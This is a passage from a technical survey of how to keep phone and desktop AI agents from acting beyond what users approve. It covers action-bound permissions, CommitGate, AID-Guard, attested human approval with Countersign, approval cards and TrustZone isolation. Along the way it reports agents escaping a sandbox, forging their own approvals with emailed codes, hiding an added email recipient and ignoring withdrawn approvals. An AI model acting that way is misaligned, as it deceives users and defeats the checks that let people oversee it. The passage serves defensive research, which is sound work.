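Some Siri actions also require the user to unlock the phone. Developers can make this requirement stricter than Apple's default for a template, but not looser. Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools can add a check that runs before every tool call and can block it. Apple advises them to start with fixed checks of this kind. It advises treating other measures, such as marking untrusted text, as extras because an attacker may find a way around them.

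These checks meet Anderson's requirements better than a rule in the prompt does, because they run outside the model. But a confirmation protects the user only if a person gives it, and attacks using malicious chargers have shown that software can sometimes fake a confirmation. Neither company gives attack success rates in its description, so these safeguards cannot be compared with Kairos.

### How far to trust the operating system

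All of these designs depend on a trustworthy operating system or host. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google’s Gemini went rogue and breached three companies*, reported that a Gemini model had escaped its sandbox and guessed passwords, so the agent itself may now be the attacker. That makes the three conditions less independent than they look, because an agent that can run its own code can search the operating system for a flaw that might let it switch off the check. An agent that can only call declared functions in approved apps has much less opportunity to do this. Phone makers can therefore make it safer to trust the operating system or host by giving agents fewer abilities, without changing any hardware.

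Ordinary isolation also makes attacks harder. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested four general-purpose agents and found that several of their protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The paper nevertheless concludes that established operating-system techniques can mitigate many of the weaknesses, although some of what agents do remains insecure by design. In Kairos, the virtual machine does not share a kernel with its host, so an agent that takes over the kernel inside it must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

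Patching makes attacks harder still, because an attacker who loses one flaw has to find another. The benefit depends on how quickly fixes reach phones, and chip makers have often been slow. For a criminal who wants one person's tax return, a fresh kernel flaw would probably cost more than the file is worth. That doesn't hold for people like the Kaspersky researchers, whose attackers had already used several such flaws against them.

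## How is permission tied to the exact action that takes effect?

After a check correctly approves sending Tax Return.pdf to Alice, other software may still change the recipient or the attachment before the message is sent. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* failure.

A secure chip alone does not close this gap, because the operating system describes the action to the chip and also passes the work to the component that sends the message. An attacker who controls the operating system can describe one message to the chip and pass a different one to that component, without forging anything. Das warns that delivering an untrusted statement to protected hardware does not make the statement true.

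An agent's action can also differ from the one approved on a phone or computer that nobody has broken into. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw, for example, ran a script whose contents had changed since it was approved. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws. The collection shows that such failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, since 13 of the flaws concern OpenClaw.

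### Das's scheme

Das tries to tie each permission to one act, in five steps:

1. The assistant proposes an act. The phone records who is asking, the action, the exact recipient, the app that will send the message and a time limit, which is 30 seconds in the tax-file example. It adds a *fingerprint* of the file, a short value computed from the contents that changes if they change, and a number it has never used before. The assistant still has no power to send anything.
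2. A protected component, such as the Secure Enclave, validates the proposal. It checks the assistant's identity, the current policy, whether the user has revoked access, and the evidence that the user approved this act.
3. The protected component signs a receipt that records what it checked. If it cannot create the receipt, it refuses the act.
4. It issues a single-use permission, valid only for that assistant, file, recipient and sending component. Another app that copies the permission cannot use it.
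5. The sending component makes the final check. It works out the file, recipient and operation from the message that is about to leave, and compares them with what the protected component approved.

In August, Das required validation rooted in hardware. The September version also allows software-only deployment, as long as nobody claims that it gives the same assurance.

Simplified, the two halves of the scheme look like this:

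```
approve(proposal):
    if the assistant, policy or user's approval is not valid: refuse
    if the user has revoked access, or the number is not new: refuse
    approved = fingerprint(assistant, action, file, recipient)
    receipt = sign(approved, number, policy version)
    return receipt, permission(approved, number, sender, expiry)

send(message, permission, receipt):
    if either signature is wrong, or this is not the named sender: refuse
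    if the permission has expired: refuse
    actual = fingerprint(assistant, action, file, recipient)
             # worked out from the message itself
    if actual differs from approved: refuse
    in one indivisible step:
        if the permission is revoked or used: refuse
        mark the number as used
        transmit the message
```

Suppose the fingerprint of the approved act is 4F2A and its number is 8051. The scheme should then handle the tax file as follows.

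| Case | What reaches the sending component | What the final check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Tax Return.pdf, addressed to Alice, with permission 8051 | Fingerprint 4F2A, number unused | The file goes to Alice |
| Substitution | Tax Return.pdf, addressed to an attacker, with permission 8051 | Fingerprint 91C7 | Refusal |
| Replay | Tax Return.pdf, addressed to Alice again, with permission 8051 | Fingerprint 4F2A, number already used | Refusal |

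The substitution fails only because the sending component reads the message itself. If it relied on the operating system to identify the recipient as Alice, it would compute 4F2A and send the file to the attacker. The indivisible step prevents a replay in which an attacker presents one permission twice at the same moment, before the number is marked as used.

Das also describes a stronger version, in which the sending component lacks something it needs, such as a decryption key or a value that unlocks transmission, until the final check succeeds. Software that skipped the check would then have nothing usable to send, or no way to send it.

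The scheme cannot check whether the user chose the right file, or whether this Alice is the accountant the user had in mind. Das acknowledges this, and also that thousands of individually approved disclosures can add up to one that nobody would have approved. To address this accumulation, Das proposes keeping a running total, for example of bytes disclosed or recipients contacted, in protected storage so that restarting the app cannot reset it.

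### CommitGate: checking authority at the moment of the effect

Santos-Grueiro built and tested a system called CommitGate for a closely related problem. It runs in front of a service that makes lasting changes, such as a ticket database or a code repository. The service may make a change only if one complete justification is valid at that moment. A justification can have five parts:

- an approval that is still in force and names the exact effect;
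- the facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of a file;
- any earlier steps that had to finish first;
- proof that the request matches the approved effect;
- confirmation that nobody has cancelled this route to the effect.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the user approves sending version 1 of the tax return, corrects a figure, approves version 2 and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, and the second is for the current version. A system that checks those two facts separately will find that both are true and send version 2, although no approval in force covers it. CommitGate refuses to send it because the two facts come from different approvals.

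The service makes its last check in the same indivisible operation as the change, so nothing can happen between the two. This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, so the approval service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact effect. The second service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the user withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

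One study tested whether agents without such protection would notice a withdrawn approval. Five models did 18 tasks on local services and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change.

| Model | No warning | Warning in the reply to the agent | Status tool available |
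|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filters refused some requests. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a warning, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for a change. An approval can also disappear after the agent last checks it, so the service needs to check it too, even when the agent is careful. There were no unauthorised changes with the protected service, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule.

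Santos-Grueiro compared defences in 300 runs that kept a ticket unchanged and altered only the approval for editing it. Checking the ticket's version missed every withdrawal of approval. Rechecking the approval shortly before the edit caught earlier withdrawals but missed those that came after the recheck. CommitGate with a reservation blocked the edit in both cases and still allowed authorised edits. However, every withdrawal came before the reservation existed, so the runs did not test the period in which a reservation can outlive its approval.

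In another 96 runs, a service that made all the same checks itself was as safe as one with CommitGate in front of it. The protection therefore comes from checking everything at the moment of the change, and a phone maker could build that into a sending component without adopting CommitGate. On a desktop computer and cloud servers, CommitGate typically added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval step, compared with a simpler program applying the same policy. The complete path took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

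Santos-Grueiro also gives a computer-checked proof that, in a mathematical model of the design, no change happens without a valid justification. The proof does not cover the Python code, and it assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact and that every protected change goes through the service.

### AID-Guard: one approval, at most one effect

A single-use permission can still lead to two effects. Suppose an agent emails Alice the tax return, and the connection drops after the mail service sends it but before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again with a new permission, Alice gets two copies. If the action were a payment, the user would pay twice. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) follows an approval through such failures as well as through substitutions.

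In AID-Guard, the user approves a list of exact effects, and a gateway turns each matching proposal into a single-use permission. An adapter, the only component that holds the service's login details, then claims the permission and submits the approved request. If the approval depends on something that could change, such as a file's version, the service must confirm that it has not changed. If the service's reply is lost, the permission still counts as used. AID-Guard allows one replacement only after the service has confirmed that the first request had no effect and has blocked it from taking effect later. If the service cannot do this, AID-Guard leaves the outcome unresolved and does not retry.

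AID-Guard requires every login, network address and process that could produce a protected effect to go through the adapter. In the test setup, the researchers listed 39 such items and related conditions. The checks passed for 20, and the other 19 did not apply. A control program with its own login then made the same change without going through AID-Guard. The prototype checks the list it receives but does not search for routes missing from it.

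Tong and colleagues altered one element of the process at a time in 13 tests, and no unauthorised effect got through. All 210 of their trials against the payment company Stripe's test system ended as predicted. In 40 further runs with Stripe and the email service Resend, they cancelled a first attempt and sent a replacement, and no duplicates occurred.

To test attacks on agents, they used AgentDojo, the same collection of simulated tasks that the Kairos researchers used. They tested each model on 144 attacks and 48 ordinary task runs.

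| Model | Harmful effects, without → with AID-Guard | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 → 0 | 41 → 20 |
| Qwen3 Max | 7 → 0 | 42 → 25 |

These attacks seldom worked even without protection, so the table is better evidence of AID-Guard's drawbacks than of its benefit. For DeepSeek, simply marking untrusted text also left no harmful effects, and the agent still completed 41 tasks. Better evidence of protection comes from a harsher test, in which the researchers submitted 44 attacks directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. All 44 succeeded without AID-Guard. With it, none succeeded, and 44 matching legitimate requests still went through.

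Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent called an approved function with slightly different details. The approved list came from the benchmark's reference answers, so it didn't cover other ways of doing the same task. In a separate run, a looser form of approval that allowed three uses raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, again with no harmful effects. A phone could avoid part of this problem by asking for approval after the agent has written the message, as Das proposes, but the user would have to confirm more often.

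AID-Guard also slowed a typical request from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds in an unoptimised Python prototype on a single computer.

### What Das has not shown

Das estimates 10 to 15 milliseconds for validation and 5 to 8 for the final check, but the parts listed for that check add up to between 2.6 and 6. Das allows at most one millisecond for rebuilding the action, which seems to include time to compare fingerprints but not to compute one from a long file. Phone users might not notice delays even several times as long, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

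The order of events is a bigger problem. The security argument requires the final check to finish before anything leaves the phone. But the discussion of speed places that check "during network transmission", and checking before sending is elsewhere listed as an example of poor implementation. If the message is already being sent, a failed check comes too late. Similarly, Das says that the design fails if information about revoked permissions is out of date, but suggests storing that information for hours or days to save power. An implementer would have to ignore the performance advice in both cases.

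The indivisible step may be the hardest part to build. It takes only a few lines in the pseudocode, but on a phone the protected processor might keep the record of used permissions while a different component transmits. If the phone crashes between the two, recording first loses the message and transmitting first allows a duplicate. Das requires that a crash not revive a used permission, but works through only a crash that happens before the permission is used. The experiments with CommitGate and AID-Guard suggest that this needs either a short period in which a withdrawal has no effect or help from the service that receives the request.

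Das's reference program rejects replayed, substituted, revoked and stolen permissions in its virtual test environment. This is evidence that the rules are consistent enough to run, but it does not show that a real phone has a component that can read the actual message and stop it.

### Which parts of a phone could rebuild the action?

As a general rule, Das places the final check at the last point where a component can still identify exactly what is going out and hold all of it back. That point depends on the effect.

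| Effect | Where Das places the check | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | After the app has assembled the text and attachments, before transmission | Encryption may hide both from every later component |
| Making a payment | Where the wallet finalises the transaction or generates its payment code | The component must know the real amount and payee |
| Using the microphone | Just before the sound reaches the app that asked for it | The check runs once, before anyone has spoken |
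| Simulating a tap | Just before the tap reaches the app | A tap contains no file, recipient or amount |

Payments look like the easiest case, because a few short fields describe the whole action. For the microphone, the check can establish which app will receive the sound, but it cannot compare the recording with an approved one because the recording does not exist yet. A simulated tap needs a second check inside the app, because the effect of the app's "send" button can only be determined there.

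Messages are difficult because apps change files before sending them. If an app compresses a photo, for example, the fingerprint of the original no longer matches. Das therefore wants the fingerprint to be taken from the final file, after all such changes but before encryption. A trustworthy component must then confirm that the final file came from the one the user approved.

In an app with end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message. The app encrypts the file before passing it on, so the operating system's network software, the modem and the messaging company's server cannot read it to recompute the fingerprint. The final check would therefore have to happen in the app, and each developer would have to add it. If the operating system is not compromised, this check could stop a misled assistant from swapping the recipient. An attacker who controls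 the operating system, however, may be able to change the file in the app's memory after the check and before encryption.

A phone maker could try to avoid this by having protected hardware encrypt the approved file with Alice's key, so that an attacker who redirected the message afterwards could not read it. But the hardware would need a reliable way to identify Alice's key, and it would have to process the whole file. Das advises keeping the protected component small and leaving bulk data to other trusted hardware near the point of sending.

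Ordinary email is easier to check because the mail provider's server can usually read the recipient and the attachment. The server could refuse to deliver an agent's message unless it came with a matching permission from the phone. This would also work for an agent that sends mail through a browser, if the server can tell the agent's messages from the user's.

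## Can an ordinary phone prove that a person approved an action?

Even if a mail server requires permission from the user's phone, an agent that can press the approval button or read the approval code can approve its own request. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) works out when a service can tell the user's approval from the agent's. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", an approval step from which the agent cannot remove the human. The paper finds that current phones already have hardware that can support such a step, but that the approval still depends on the phone's operating system.

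### The parties and their channels

The model starts with a *human*, a *platform* and a *service*. The platform is the computer the agent runs on, and the agent is assumed to control all of it. The service, such as a bank or mail provider, carries out the action. It is assumed to be honest and to do exactly what the human approved. All messages between the human and the service pass through the platform. The model can also include a fourth party, a *trusted device* that the agent does not control, such as a phone or a hardware wallet (a small device that protects cryptocurrency keys).

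An approval protocol must meet two requirements. When an honest person approves an action, the service must accept the approval. Whenever the service accepts an approval for a particular message, such as "Send Tax Return.pdf to Alice", the person must have seen a request for that message and agreed to it. Breckenridge and colleagues call the second requirement *approval-binding*.

They describe each channel between two parties by what the agent can do to it:

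| Channel | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent send false messages on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The agent can delay or drop messages on all four, so even a good protocol can't guarantee that an approval arrives.

### Why the platform alone is not enough

Without a trusted device, no protocol can meet both requirements. The proof has the agent impersonate the human. In the model, the human starts with no secret, and everything they learn later comes through the platform, where the agent can read it. The agent can therefore work out what the human would send if they agreed, and send it without showing the human anything. The service must accept these messages because they are the same ones it would receive in an honest approval.

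The result holds even for a hypothetical person who can do cryptography in their head. A password would not help a real person for long, because the agent could read it as soon as they typed it.

The proof assumes that the agent controls the whole platform. If a sound operating system keeps the agent away from the approval button, a software prompt on the same computer can still work.

### What a trusted device has to provide

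Adding a trusted device is not always enough either. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a suitable protocol exists exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- **Between the human and the device:** the device can show the human something the agent cannot read, or the human can send the device something the agent cannot forge.
- **Between the service and the device:** the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

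In the table's terms, each condition requires either a channel to the human or from the service that is confidential or secure, or a channel from the human or to the service that is authentic or secure.

If the first condition fails, the agent can impersonate the human to the device by reading whatever the device shows and forging the human's replies. If the second fails, the agent can impersonate the device to the service. It can run a software imitation of the device, register a key for the imitation and approve its own requests without using the real device.

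The researchers show that the conditions are sufficient by constructing protocols that work whenever both hold. The device creates a signing key, and the service obtains the public half, which lets it verify signatures but not make them. If the device has an authentic channel to the service, it sends the public half over that channel. If it has only a confidential channel from the service, the service first sends it a secret key, which the device uses to authenticate the public half.

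Approval can work in two ways. If the human has an authentic channel to the device, they use it to tell the device which message to sign. If the device has a confidential channel to the human, it shows them the message with a fresh random code, which they type into the platform. The agent cannot guess the code, so the device can treat the correct code as the human's approval. In both cases the device signs only approved messages, and the proof assumes that nobody can forge its signature.

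### Screens, buttons and keys

A service cannot observe these channels directly. It has to infer them from evidence about the device's screen, buttons and keys.

A screen that the agent cannot read is enough on the human's side, because the device can use the random code. A keypad that software cannot operate is also enough if the human can enter the whole message on it. Most devices have only a confirmation button, which sends a "yes" without specifying the message. A button works only with a *trusted display*, where the agent cannot imitate or cover the request. Otherwise, the agent could show "Send to Alice" on the computer while the device signs a message to a stranger.

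The service needs an attested key from the device. The attestation shows that the key was generated inside a genuine device, so the agent cannot register a key of its own.

Some users might give the agent their key to save effort, or so that they can blame the agent later. The protocol can withstand this if the attestation also shows that the user cannot extract the key. The researchers call such a protocol *strong*. A *weak* protocol works only if the user does not share the key.

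| Device | Trusted display | Confirmation that software cannot fake | Attested key | Key the user cannot extract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Nano X wallet with a device-held key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| The same wallet with a key from the recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Push-approval app (Duo Mobile, set to require a biometric) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Fails |
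| Emailed code | No | No | No | No | Fails |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes, if the operating system is sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

The first row describes what the wallet's hardware could support. Using that capability would require a purpose-built app, because most existing Ledger apps sign with keys that the owner can recover from a written phrase.

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against it. It protects its signing key well, but the user has to rely on the computer to describe what they are signing. The researchers assumed in Duo Mobile's favour that it signs what it displays. Its weakness is that an agent that reads the activation code on the computer may be able to register a key of its own, and the service receives no evidence that would rule this out.

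Emailed codes don't reliably prove that a person approved an action. In experiments, most models with access to a user's email sometimes used an emailed code to raise their own spending limit without permission.

### Countersign on Android and iOS

Countersign turns an ordinary phone into the trusted device:

1. The app generates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the public half to the service, together with attestation evidence.
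2. When an action needs approval, the app displays the exact message.
3. The user approves with a fingerprint or their face.
4. The secure hardware signs the text that the app displayed, and the service verifies the signature.

The two platforms divide the work differently.

| What has to be true | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key stays in secure hardware | Hardware enforces this, and the key's certificate confirms it | Hardware enforces this, and the attested app vouches for the key |
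| Each signature needs a new biometric check | Hardware enforces this, and the certificate confirms it | Hardware enforces this for the key the app creates, but the service has to trust the app's claim |
| The message on the screen is the one signed | The app ensures this if the operating system is sound | Same |
| No other app covers the request | The app blocks overlays and checks that its window is uncovered | The operating system does not allow apps to cover each other |
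| The operating system is unmodified | Google supplies evidence with each approval | The service has to assume it |

On Android, the key's certificate can be traced to a Google root certificate and identifies the app that made the key. A separate Google service, Play Integrity, reports whether the phone is certified and its system image is unmodified. It also reports whether the app matches the version on Google Play.

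Apple's equivalent, App Attest, confirms that a genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine Apple device, but its keys cannot require Face ID. Countersign therefore creates a second key in the Secure Enclave that requires a biometric check, and uses the App Attest key to certify it.

On both systems, the secure hardware can verify that a biometric check succeeded, but not what was on the screen. An attacker who controls the operating system could show the user "Send to Alice" while giving the hardware a message to a stranger. The operating system is therefore part of the trusted computing base for every approval, even though it can't extract the key or fake a fingerprint.

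The core of each phone app takes only about 150 lines of code, and the service's part about 800. The harder part of adoption is probably changing each service to require these approvals. The prototype also has no way to recover a lost key.

### What current phones lack

Android has had a feature that closes the display gap. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt that the trusted execution environment displays itself, so the approval should be trustworthy even if an attacker controls Android's kernel. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the environment signed the message together with a fingerprint of what it had displayed.

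The feature depended on hardware as well as software. Android requires trusted firmware in every component involved, including the display panel's driver. If the user confirms with a physical button, components controlled by the kernel must be unable to drive the wire connected to it. An update might therefore be unable to add this form of the feature to a phone with the wrong wiring.

Android's developers said they deprecated Protected Confirmation because few app developers used it and because phone makers had to maintain a lot of device-specific code in the trusted execution environment, with no shared version. They acknowledged that the more common alternatives were less secure. They later reversed the code change that deprecated the feature, calling it an "inadvertent partial deprecation", but Breckenridge and colleagues still describe the feature as deprecated in 2026 and urge mobile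 operating system companies to provide a replacement. This history suggests that the main obstacles are maintenance work and low demand, since Android already had a working design.

On the iPhone, App Attest provides no evidence about whether the phone is *jailbroken*, meaning that someone has removed Apple's restrictions on its operating system. An app on a jailbroken phone may falsely report that the signing key requires a biometric. On Android, the service can verify that requirement from the key's certificate.

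Attestation can also go out of date. Countersign requests a new Play Integrity report for every approval, but Android checks its system only when the phone starts. If an attacker takes over the kernel later, the reports may still look normal until the next restart. On an iPhone, App Attest issues its attestation once, so the evidence may date from when the user registered the app, possibly months or years earlier.

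### When the agent runs on the approving phone

Countersign offers the most protection when the agent runs outside the phone, such as on a laptop or a cloud server, because the agent would have to break into the phone to forge an approval. The assistants in the dispute over Siri, however, run on the phone itself.

An agent that uses accessibility services may be able to read another app's screen and tap its buttons. It could then read a secret code or press "Approve", as the malicious chargers did. Countersign is designed on the assumption that other software can read its screen, and it requires a biometric instead of a tap. If the agent has only an app's ordinary powers, the approval should be reliable even when the agent and Countersign run on the same phone. The researchers infer this from how the platforms work and do not report testing it by attacking the app.

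If the agent takes over the operating system, it controls what the user sees, so the protection fails. An assistant built into the operating system may already have more power than an ordinary app, so its maker would have to show separately that the assistant cannot alter the approval screen.

Who can enforce an approval also depends on where the action takes effect. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a valid approval, wherever the agent runs. Turning on the phone's microphone involves no outside service, so the phone would need a local service to check approvals, one the agent cannot control. If that service is part of the operating system, the signed approval still depends on the operating system to enforce it.

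### Showing people what they are approving

A signature can show that someone approved a message, but not that they understood it. It therefore matters what the approval request shows them, and agents often write these requests themselves.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested an alternative called ASU. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway creates an approval card from the action itself and displays it on the user's phone. When the user approves, the phone signs a fingerprint of the action with a *passkey*, a signing key stored on the phone. The gateway then carries out its stored copy of the action, so the agent cannot substitute another. The agent can add an explanation, but the card marks it as untrusted.

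In one test, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly adds a blind copy to another address. The agent's description leaves out the extra recipient, while the card lists it in the title. All 15 language models that judged both versions approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

The table shows the broader results. The simulated approvers judged attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent lied about its action. The language models judged a separate set of 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests.

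| Approver and measure | Agent's description | Card based on the real action |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated approver that compares the display with the task: successful attacks | 54% | 3% |
| Simulated approver that believes the agent's explanation: successful attacks | 54% | 54%, or 5% with the explanation removed |
| Language models: attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Language models: harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

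In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, the model objected to placeholder text from the test material that appeared on the card. Without those refusals, the refusal rate for these requests would be about 2%. The results show that the card contains the information needed to catch most of these attacks, but because none of the approvers was a person, they don't show how often a busy phone user would notice it.

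Small details of the display can matter. In one attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters before a harmful command to push it off the screen. ASU replaced the blanks with a short marker and flagged the command. Showing only the payee and amount, as some payment systems do, was also riskier than showing the full card. When the agent's description was honest, another simulated approver let through 20% of attacks when it saw the short display and 6% when it saw the full card.

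ASU still shares one weakness with the security key. A passkey signs data without displaying it, so the user has to trust the page that shows the card.

#### The second device made no measurable difference

Kodathala and colleagues also displayed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results were the same as ASU's in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and approver, and in all the AgentDojo tests. The three differences arose because ASU let users approve similar actions in advance, not because it used a phone.

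These results are consistent with the impossibility proof because the attacker in the experiments controlled the agent but never the computer's display, while the proof assumes the agent controls the whole computer. A second device should help when an attacker may control the screen, or when someone else needs a signed record of the approval. If an attacker can only plant text for the agent to read, a well-protected prompt on the same phone may work just as well.

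#### How many prompts people would face

With ASU, the simulated approvers completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But a compromised agent can send many more requests to increase the chance that the user approves one. Against a simulated approver that sometimes missed details, this attack always worked when requests were unlimited, and it worked in 45% to 60% of trials when they were limited. None of the seven agent programs in which this could be measured had such limits.

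Asking for approval less often can also let attacks through. In a simulation where approvers became less careful with each prompt, 35% of attacks got through when every action needed approval, and 62% when none did. When only amounts and new payees needed approval, 31% got through, mostly by using actions that no longer required it. The best policy depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people would become less careful.

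An approval system also has to analyze an action well enough to describe it. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) presents CIM, a prototype for agents that run computer commands. CIM analyzes the actual command, including any hidden instructions it can decode, and warns the user about dangerous effects. If it cannot determine what a command does, it labels the command "uninspectable" and asks the user. A list of trusted tools lets some commands run without a prompt.

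Weng tested CIM on two public collections of commands. Of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary tools, CIM let 10.0% through without a prompt, all of which used tools on the trusted list. Of 28,798 normal commands, it prompted for 95.9% and labelled 87.0% uninspectable. Shortening the trusted list would catch more misuse but cause even more prompts. Weng concludes that a system that analyzes commands only at this boundary cannot avoid the trade-off. CIM also depends on every action passing through it and on the agent being unable to interfere with the prompt, but the prototype enforces neither condition.

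Phone actions that apps offer as declared functions may be easier to describe than computer commands. But when an agent simulates a tap, the approval system may only be able to show the user which button the agent wants to press.

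## What can existing phone hardware enforce if the operating system is compromised?

Most of the checks described so far assume that no attacker controls the operating system. Phones contain hardware that can resist an attacker who does, but phone makers use it mainly to protect keys and fingerprints. Researchers have tried to use the same hardware to control microphones, screens and radios. Whether their designs could run on phones already sold depends on what changes they require.

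### Four kinds of change

| Deepest change needed | Who can make it | What it can add | Possible on a phone already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App update | The app's developer | A check inside the app, or approvals signed with a hardware-protected key | Yes |
| Operating-system update | Apple on iPhones, Google and the phone maker on Android | Checks on all apps, and repairs to known flaws | Yes, while the maker supports the phone |
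| Signed firmware | The phone or chip maker that holds the signing key | Use of the chip's isolation hardware against the operating system itself | Yes, if the chip has the right controllers |
| New silicon or wiring | Chip and phone makers | Isolation hardware that the phone lacks | No |

A protection works "without hardware redesign" if a maker can install it through app updates, operating-system updates or signed firmware. App and operating-system updates alone give little protection against an attacker who controls the kernel, because the attacker can alter the updated code too. The main exception is software that relies on hardware the kernel cannot override, as Countersign does for its signing key. A phone maker generally has to change firmware to keep a hostile operating system away from the microphone or the screen. Das's claim about existing phones therefore depends largely on what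 firmware can do against this attacker.

Very few organisations can change that firmware. *Assurance and Control over Sensitive Data on Personal Devices* (Lentz, 2020) describes how a typical chip starts. Code fixed in the chip checks the next program's signature against a key that the manufacturer has permanently recorded there, and each program then checks the one after it. The developer of a rival assistant could write a better check but couldn't install it in the firmware unless the manufacturer signed it.

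### How TrustZone divides a phone

*TrustZone* is a set of security extensions to Arm processors, the dominant type in phones. It divides the phone into a secure side and an ordinary side that runs Android and its apps. Each processor core runs code for one side at a time. Every request a core sends to memory or a peripheral carries an extra bit showing which side it came from, and controllers elsewhere on the chip use that bit to accept or refuse the request.

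| What TrustZone divides | Component that enforces the division | What the component can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Address-space controller | Refuse ordinary-side requests for areas reserved for the secure side |
| Interrupts, the signals peripherals use to get the processor's attention | Interrupt controller | Deliver chosen signals only to the secure side |
| Peripherals | A controller that differs between chip makers | Refuse ordinary-side requests to the camera, for example |
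| Memory requests from peripherals | On Lentz's test chip, the same controller | Class a peripheral as ordinary, so that it cannot reach secure memory |

A small program called the *secure monitor* handles every switch between the two sides. It is the most privileged software on the processor.

Phone makers use the secure side for a few services of their own, such as fingerprint recognition and copy protection for films. The secure side can read the ordinary side's memory, so a flaw in one of these services can endanger Android. Attackers have compromised Android by first breaking into a secure service. Adding more software to the secure side therefore adds security risk.

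### SeCloak: switching peripherals off

Lentz, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *SeCloak*, used TrustZone to let people switch off peripherals even when Android and its kernel are hostile. The process has five steps:

1. The user chooses settings in an ordinary Android app, such as turning the microphone off.
2. The app passes the settings to a small kernel on the secure side. Hostile software may alter them on the way.
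3. The secure kernel takes over the screen and the hardware buttons. It displays the settings it received and turns on a light that Android can never control.
4. The user presses the Home button to confirm or the Back button to cancel.
5. If the user confirms, the secure kernel sets the controllers to refuse Android's requests to the chosen peripherals.

The confirmation screen is the kind of trusted display that Countersign lacks. Android could imitate the screen, but it could not turn on the light, and it could not press the button while the secure kernel is waiting. Android can still read the screen, because the component that draws the picture counts as ordinary and Lentz and colleagues had to make the secure image readable from the ordinary side. Letting Android read the screen is harmless for a list of settings, but it would rule out approval by secret code.

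Keeping Android usable was harder than blocking its access to peripherals, because the controller on the test chip could block some peripherals only in groups. For example, the touchscreen uses one of 64 connection pins that share a single setting. SeCloak blocks the whole group and intercepts each request Android makes to it. The secure kernel carries out requests for permitted peripherals and rejects the rest.

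#### Tests and overhead

Lentz and colleagues tested SeCloak on a development board with an NXP i.MX6 chip and Android 7.1, not on a retail phone. The secure kernel has just under 15,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 13 million in Linux. They changed one line of Linux and added a module, but didn't have to change Android or its apps.

They measured how long Linux took to read or write a control register on the Wi-Fi chip:

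| Operation | Unmodified Linux | Linux with the altered line | Intercepted by SeCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.11 microseconds | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| Write | 0.29 microseconds | 0.33 | 1.19 |

Reads became about ten times slower, but transfers of a 10 MB file over Wi-Fi showed no visible slowdown. The Wi-Fi chip moves the data to and from memory itself, and the processor needs only a few dozen register operations to start each transfer.

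#### Limits

SeCloak depends on a genuine startup process and a complete description of the phone's hardware. Android can still use any peripheral that the description leaves out. Kaspersky found undocumented registers in iPhones, which suggests that a chip's published documentation may not be enough to write a complete description.

Restarting the board also makes every peripheral available again. SeCloak therefore stops Android from restarting the board while any peripheral is switched off, though the user can force a restart with the hardware buttons.

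The firmware in the peripherals is a more serious problem, because Lentz's thesis assumes it is trustworthy. Blocking Android's access to a modem does not cut the modem's power, and a blocked peripheral may stay fully active because Android can no longer tell it to sleep. SeCloak's app asks Android to turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth before the block begins, but a hostile Android can ignore this. A modem with hostile firmware could presumably keep transmitting after the user had switched it "off". This would matter to a journalist who needs to hide their location, one of the users Lentz and colleagues had in mind.

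### Why judging a message is harder

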